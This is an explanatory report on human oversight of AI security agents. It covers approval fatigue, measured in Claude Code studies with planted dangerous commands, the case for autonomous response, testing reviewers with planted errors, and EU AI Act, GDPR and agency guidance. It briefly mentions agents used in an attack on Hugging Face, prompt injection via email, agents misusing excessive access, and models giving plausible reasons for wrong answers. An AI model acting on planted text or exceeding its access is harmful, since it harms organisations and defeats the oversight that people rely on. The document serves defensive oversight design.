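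The design of the task also affects whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that hurried people relied more on automation in some studies and less in others, so giving analysts more time may not be enough to make them question the agent.

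### Approval fatigue

In its August post, NIST warns about too many approval requests and cites a known attack on login systems. An attacker who has stolen a password sends login requests to the owner's phone until the owner approves one to make them stop. If people approve an agent's requests in the same way, their consent will be recorded even though they gave the matter no thought. NIST also warns that an agent's requests for help can become a way to obtain passwords.

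The clearest measurements come from programming. Anthropic's agent Claude Code has traditionally asked its user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. This figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if three requests in 100 were bad.

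In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic tested whether people noticed a bad request by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which it did not let run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a bank. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and an analyst protecting her employer has more reason to pay attention. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check. Still, the decline over a session is a serious concern for analysts who work long shifts.

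Users treated larger decisions differently, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for whole tasks. They may have rejected many because they wanted a different result, not because they saw a danger, but they had evidently read the plans. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce fatigue. At the invented bank, an analyst could approve one plan for the loan officer's alert, such as disabling her account and isolating a named server that her laptop had contacted. The gateway would then allow only those actions on those targets, and the agent would have to ask again before doing anything else.

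Habits can also change the model's level of authority without anyone deciding to change it. A manager told Thurner and colleagues that staff might find the model is usually right, skip a review because it is easier, and then skip more. Eventually the model could be making most of the decisions, although the written procedure still requires a person to make them.

### The case for responding at machine speed

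Supporters of autonomous response can cite these findings to argue against requiring human approval. If a tired analyst approves nearly everything, waiting for her gives the attacker more time and prevents few mistakes. On this view, an organisation should focus on making the automated decision more accurate and let the system act.

Attackers can already work faster than an analyst can review. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's many agents together took about 17,600 recorded actions over at most five days. They averaged at least 2.4 actions a minute, a rate that would add 12 more during a five-minute review. Defenders may have to face attacks this fast, though one incident can't establish how fast attackers usually move.

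Waiting in a queue adds to the delay. Suppose 40 alerts arrive together at a centre with four analysts. If each alert takes five minutes, the analysts finish the last one after 50 minutes. If each infected laptop infects one more every ten minutes, one infected laptop becomes 32 (2⁵) in that time. Automatically isolating the first laptop within a minute would probably have prevented it from infecting any others.

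Many alerts never reach a person. Fatouros and colleagues cite industry surveys in which about two-thirds of security teams could not keep up with their alerts, and most breaches followed alerts that nobody had investigated. Without an automatic decision, those alerts would have received no decision. Security chiefs interviewed by Thurner and colleagues also described automation as essential. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already uses a language model to help with alerts about an account logging in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time.

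Mistakes may also do less harm than delay. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that accidentally locking an account is "not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky, and a manager gave the examples of a model isolating a critical server or blocking a legitimate business partner. The two analysts may have been thinking of different accounts. A receptionist can probably wait until morning, but a payments manager who loses access an hour before a deadline may not be able to undo the damage.

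An automatic system can repeat one mistake many times before anyone notices, and an attacker can try to cause that mistake by planting text in an email. The need for speed is a strong reason to automate some actions, but it does not justify giving an agent general authority to respond.

An organisation can get most of the speed of automation by authorising narrow, reversible actions in advance. The hypothetical bank's rules for isolating laptops already work this way. Staff could test the rules when no attack was under way, and the agent can act in seconds within limits that people set.

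Some attacks are urgent and would require a drastic response, such as an intruder on a bank's payments server at three in the morning. The bank can authorise its AI agent in advance to take the smaller step of blocking one suspicious address for up to 30 minutes while the agent wakes an analyst. The block may interrupt some legitimate traffic, but payments can continue.

A supporter of wider autonomy could reply that a capable attacker will switch to another address and carry on. The disagreement depends on how often small steps fail before a person can respond, which a bank can test by replaying past attacks. Suppose the authorised steps would have held the attacker for 30 minutes in 36 of 40 attacks. The bank could use the other four to decide which further step to authorise or where it needs someone on duty overnight. Future attacks may be faster, so the bank should repeat the test with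 an attacking agent in a test network.

### What makes a review real

Analysts need enough time to consider each action that still needs approval. An analyst who spends five minutes on each request can review 12 an hour. If two analysts receive 30 requests an hour between them during an outbreak, the backlog grows by six every hour. The bank should decide beforehand which requests can wait and whom to call in. Otherwise, the analysts will probably spend less time on each request.

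They also need evidence not written by the agent. In the loan officer's case, the analyst's phone call provided it. Rereading the agent's summary could have shown her whether it was consistent, but not whether it was true. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer and that its citations are not always reliable.

For serious decisions, the bank could show the analyst the original log entries and email and ask for a provisional judgement before revealing the agent's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* notes that deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduces over-reliance. Singh and colleagues warn that delaying the advice can also lead people to ignore it when it is right. The bank might therefore require an explanation whenever the two judgements differ, whichever one the analyst chooses.

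Analysts must be able to refuse as easily as they approve. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a form, the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that more mistakes will get through. Managers can also pressure analysts to approve by judging them on how many alerts they close in an hour. The bank should also make clear who is accountable for a wrong decision, since Thurner and colleagues' interviewees thought people feel less responsible when they share a decision with an AI system.

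Finally, the bank has to measure whether analysts disagree with the agent when it is wrong. It can plant false recommendations among the real ones, as Bono and Anthropic did, and set the gateway to block any planted action that an analyst approves. The planted errors should include both attacks labelled harmless and innocent users flagged as attackers, because analysts may be good at catching only one kind. If analysts catch 24 of 30 planted errors in a month, their catch rate is 80 percent, give or take about 14 points. Several months of results would show whether they catch fewer late in a shift.

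The share of planted errors that analysts catch is a much more useful measure of their review than their ordinary refusal rate. Analysts who refuse 3 percent of requests may be careless, or the agent may be excellent, but a low catch rate is clearer evidence of poor review. If analysts catch only three of 30 planted errors, requiring their approval delays the agent's actions but does little to check them. The bank should then send analysts fewer requests with better evidence, and test them again. If the catch rate stays low, the bank can authorise the action in advance within narrow limits, provided the action is easy to reverse. Otherwise, the agent should only advise.

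## Where EU law and official guidance require human oversight

So far the invented bank has chosen which actions need an analyst's approval, but if it operates in the European Union, the law limits that choice. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions about people. Cybersecurity agencies also publish guidance on oversight, which is stricter than these laws in places but not binding.

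### Which security models are high-risk

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two routes to the high-risk category. Annex I covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, if the AI is a safety component or is itself the product and if product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas. Two of these areas matter most to security teams:

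- **Biometrics**, which includes identifying people remotely by their faces.
- **Critical infrastructure**, which covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, narrow both areas. Recital 54 excludes biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and data protection. Recital 55, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health and safety, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

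The bank's malware classifier is outside the high-risk category because banking is not among the kinds of infrastructure that Annex III lists, and because the classifier's only purpose is cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also excludes a similar model, which monitors an electricity grid's network traffic for intrusions and malware and alerts security staff.

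Other binding rules still apply to the classifier. Article 4 of the AI Act requires the bank to support its staff's understanding of AI, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to manage the risks of their computer systems since January 2025. The AI Act classification could also change if the bank used a model to score employees for suspicious behaviour. That model might come under a different entry in Annex III, which covers AI that monitors and evaluates people at work. The two cybersecurity exclusions would not clearly exempt it, because they were written for biometrics and infrastructure.

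The Commission's guidelines are advisory. The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines were due by February 2, 2026 but appeared only in May, and the consultation on the draft ran until June 23, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

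In the European Commission's view, adding a human reviewer does not change a system's high-risk classification, because it does not change what the system is for. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders, but not for one that recommends an outcome in a particular case. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. Dividing the work among several models does not avoid the classification either, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

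### A safety model in a power plant

Suppose a gas-fired power plant protects its turbine with a model that reads temperature and vibration sensors and shuts off the fuel when it predicts a dangerous failure. The European Commission lists triggering a safe stop as a safety function, so this model would be high-risk if a member state has formally identified the plant's operator as a critical entity. Without that designation, the draft would leave the same model outside Annex III.

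This part of Annex III covers cameras and radar that directly protect a plant's perimeter, even if they don't use facial recognition. It does not cover a model that only forecasts demand for electricity. Safety components in nuclear energy production are also excluded because separate treaties and laws govern them, although the electrical parts of a nuclear plant may be covered.

The requirement is much less clear for a model that only warns staff. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page treats a model that detects anomalies in a grid's data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown. The same page excludes a model that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because it merely "exists to enrich the decision-making process". An operator who uses a model to decide whether to shut down part of the grid could reasonably describe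 it either way. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own view that human involvement doesn't affect classification.

In deciding whether an AI system is a safety component, the Commission suggests considering whether another system could prevent the harm if the AI failed. A plant with an independent mechanical shut-off might therefore argue that its turbine model is not a safety component. That gives operators a reason to install backups, but two plants could then run the same model under different rules.

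For a security team, the hardest case is an agent that can act on the plant's control computers. If it wrongly isolated the computer that controls the turbine during a fault and workers were hurt, the operator could argue that the agent is used solely for cybersecurity, as recital 55's exclusion requires. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since added a rule to Article 6 that AI systems whose failure "would endanger health and safety" count as safety components. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the exclusion may not apply to an agent with this much control.

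The Commission's draft came out two months before the Omnibus became law. In its example of a grid security model, the model operates independently of the systems that control the grid. No court has ruled on a model that is connected to those systems. The operator can largely avoid the question by having its gateway block the agent from acting on control computers, which would be sensible anyway.

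### Face recognition at the door and on the ceiling

The third example is a camera system at the bank's headquarters. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Whether a system meets this definition can depend on where the camera is placed.

| Invented system at the bank | Likely classification under the Commission's draft | Reason |
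|---|---|---|
| An employee looks into a camera to unlock her laptop | Not high-risk | It only confirms that she is who she claims to be |
| Staff face a camera at the vault door, which compares them with everyone allowed in | Not high-risk | They present themselves knowingly, so the identification is not remote |
| Ceiling cameras in the lobby compare every visitor with photographs of 50 barred people | High-risk | Visitors take no active part |
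| Ceiling cameras follow a visitor by the colour of his coat | Not high-risk as biometric identification | The system uses no biometric data |

A notice in the lobby would not change the third row, because the European Commission requires people's active participation, and knowing about the cameras is not enough. Recital 54 would not exclude the system either, since keeping barred people out of a building is physical security. The classification doesn't make the cameras lawful, and the bank would still need a legal basis under the GDPR, which gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people.

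The Commission's draft is fairly lenient about camera checks at entrances. A stadium may check everyone at the gate against a blacklist without operating a high-risk system, because people step in front of the camera to get in. Ticket holders have little real choice about this. The draft therefore gives much more weight to whether people participate knowingly than to whether they could refuse.

### Duties for a high-risk system

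The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The bank would be the deployer of a camera system it bought. A power company that built its own turbine model would be both provider and deployer.

**Article 12** requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people recognise risks, monitor the system's operation and notice substantial changes to it. The Act sets more specific requirements for remote biometric identification, so the bank's camera system would have to record when each use began and ended, which database it searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 does not prescribe a way to make the log tamper-resistant, such as the hash chain in the bank's design.

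Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The Act does not set a minimum rate at which they must catch errors, so an organisation could provide every required feature and still have reviewers who approve almost anything.

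For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, but the bank could not use that exception.

Suppose 4,000 people enter the lobby each working day and the system wrongly matches one in 1,000. That makes four false matches a day, or 80 in a month of 20 working days. If a guard wrongly confirms 10 percent of them, the bank will stop eight innocent visitors a month. If a second guard with the same error rate must also confirm each match, and judges independently, the number falls to 0.8. But if the second guard just agrees with the first, it stays at eight. The bank should therefore hide the first guard's answer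 from the second.

The second check also causes more correct matches to be rejected. If each guard recognises a barred person 90 percent of the time, two independent guards will both confirm only 81 percent of correct matches. The Act still requires the second check, to protect people from wrongful identification. In malware containment, catching infections usually matters more than avoiding false alarms, because a missed infection can spread within minutes, and the Act imposes no two-person rule there.

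**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy measures in its instructions and protect the system against attacks such as tampered training data and inputs designed to fool the model. For the turbine model, robustness could include a backup that shuts off the fuel if the model stops responding. The Act gives no general accuracy figure, so "appropriate" will depend largely on technical standards. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products. Under the Omnibus, a provider that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

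**Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and monitor the system. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

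The Act also requires an employer to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The bank would have to do this for its ceiling cameras, which would scan staff as well as visitors, even if its security team preferred to keep the cameras secret.

### Application dates after the Omnibus

None of these four articles applies yet. The EU postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, set the following dates.

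| Date | Systems covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III | The ceiling cameras and the turbine model |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk systems under the product rules of Annex I | An AI safety component in a lift that needs outside assessment |
| August 2, 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use before the rules applied | A city's existing face recognition system |

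The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, which must apply by August 2, 2028.

Private organisations may be able to keep older systems for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a camera system before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. The bank could therefore install such a system in 2029 and still have no duties under these articles.

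This exception suits machines that rarely change better than machine-learning models. A provider may replace the camera system's recognition model every few months, and the Omnibus does not explain when a new model counts as a significant change in design. A cautious bank would ask the provider to record each change and the reason for treating it as minor.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

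Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, regardless of how the AI Act classifies a system. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

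Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The human review can come after the decision, so a bank relying on one of these exceptions could block an account at once and have someone consider the customer's objection the same day.

The meaning of "solely" matters because a bank can add an employee who approves whatever a model recommends. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. That advice is not binding, but the EU Court of Justice took a similarly broad view of Article 22 in a judgment on December 7, 2023.

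The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and explained in general terms how it was calculated, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

The Court reasoned as follows:

1. The term "decision" in the GDPR is broad and can include calculating a probability about a person.
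2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically from personal data.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.
4. If only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant would have a gap in her protection, since the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court did not set a percentage threshold for "strongly".

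The same reasoning could apply to a fraud system. Suppose the invented bank buys fraud scores from an outside company and freezes a customer's account whenever the score exceeds 0.95. The company would be in a similar position to SCHUFA, because it calculates a score from personal data and the bank nearly always follows that score. Both the company and the bank might then have duties under Article 22.

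The answer is less certain in other versions of the example.

| What happens at the bank | Does Article 22 apply? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A model holds a card payment for two minutes until the customer confirms it | Probably not | How much inconvenience counts as significant |
| A model freezes a customer's only account for a week | Probably | Whether payment or fraud law authorises the freeze |
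| An analyst approves the freeze, but has followed the model in 998 of the last 1,000 cases | Possibly | Whether SCHUFA's reasoning extends to a reviewer inside the same organisation |
| The bank's agent disables a loan officer's work account for an hour | Probably not | The answer could change if she loses pay or faces discipline |

The high agreement rate in the third row does not by itself prove that the analyst's review is a formality. The bank could defend the review with results from tests with planted errors and records of independent checks, such as the analyst's phone call to the loan officer.

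A Dutch case is closer to account suspension than SCHUFA is. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, and losing a source of income is more serious than losing access to a computer for an hour. Still, the ruling makes it hard to argue that Article 22 never covers security and fraud decisions.

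EU law gives fraud prevention some special treatment. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which the law may authorise automated decisions. EU payment law lets a bank block a card or other payment instrument on suspicion of fraud. It is unclear whether this permission extends to freezing the whole account or to letting a model decide alone.

The AI Act would not fill this gap, because its Annex III entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A fraud model could therefore be outside the Act's high-risk category while its decisions fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. An analyst with real influence over a fraud decision can take it out of Article 22, whereas the ceiling cameras would remain high-risk under the Act even if an analyst were added.

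### Guidance on operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as running a turbine or a water pump. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The principles are not legally binding on operators.

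The guidance is much stricter than the AI Act on language models. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. The Act has no such rule and would let a provider use a language model to shut down a turbine if the system met the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and oversight, though the provider might find it very hard to show that the system met them.

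The agencies hold people responsible for safety and recommend keeping a person involved in important decisions. They also warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills to run a plant without it. The turbine's operator could have staff practise a manual shutdown every few months, because staff who forget how to do one may be unable to use their right to override the model.

The guidance also calls for fail-safe mechanisms, so that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. At the invented plant, a mechanical device could shut off the fuel whenever the turbine spins too fast, whatever the model predicts. If the model misses one dangerous event in 100 and the device misses one in 1,000, both will miss only one in 100,000, provided their failures are independent. If both rely on a speed sensor that fails in one event in 1,000, both will miss at least one in 1,000,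 so the device needs its own sensor.

The agencies also recommend designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access back into it. A security agent could then examine copies of the plant's logs but not send commands to the turbine. This would prevent the accident in which the agent isolates a control computer, and strengthen the operator's argument that it uses the agent only for cybersecurity.

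Human approval, which the guidance favours, is too slow for some attacks and some physical faults. If a turbine can fail within two seconds, the plant should leave the shutdown to a simple automatic device that engineers have tested, and keep human review for decisions such as when to restart.

In May 2026, six national cyber agencies published guidance on AI agents. It warns that agents with excessive access can misuse it under a trusted identity, a risk relevant to a bank. The guidance is advisory, like NIST's work on agent identity, but a bank could still face legal consequences if this weakness led to a breach of the GDPR or the rules on operational resilience.

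### The UK code

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. It uses "shall" for core requirements and "should" for recommendations, but an organisation that has not agreed to follow the code has no legal duty to do either.

Under one of its 13 principles, on human responsibility, developers and operators should build in a way for people to oversee a system, and developers should make its outputs easy for people to assess. If an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, it "shall" design, verify and maintain technical measures that support that oversight. The invented bank could use its planted errors to verify such measures. Another principle calls for operators to log system and user actions and to analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour, including drift.

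The code covers AI systems generally, so it would apply to the bank's malware classifier and investigating agent, which the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover. No regulator could enforce the code, but the bank could make parts of it binding by writing them into its contracts. If the classifier's vendor promised to follow the code and then failed to keep logs, the bank could enforce that promise under the contract.
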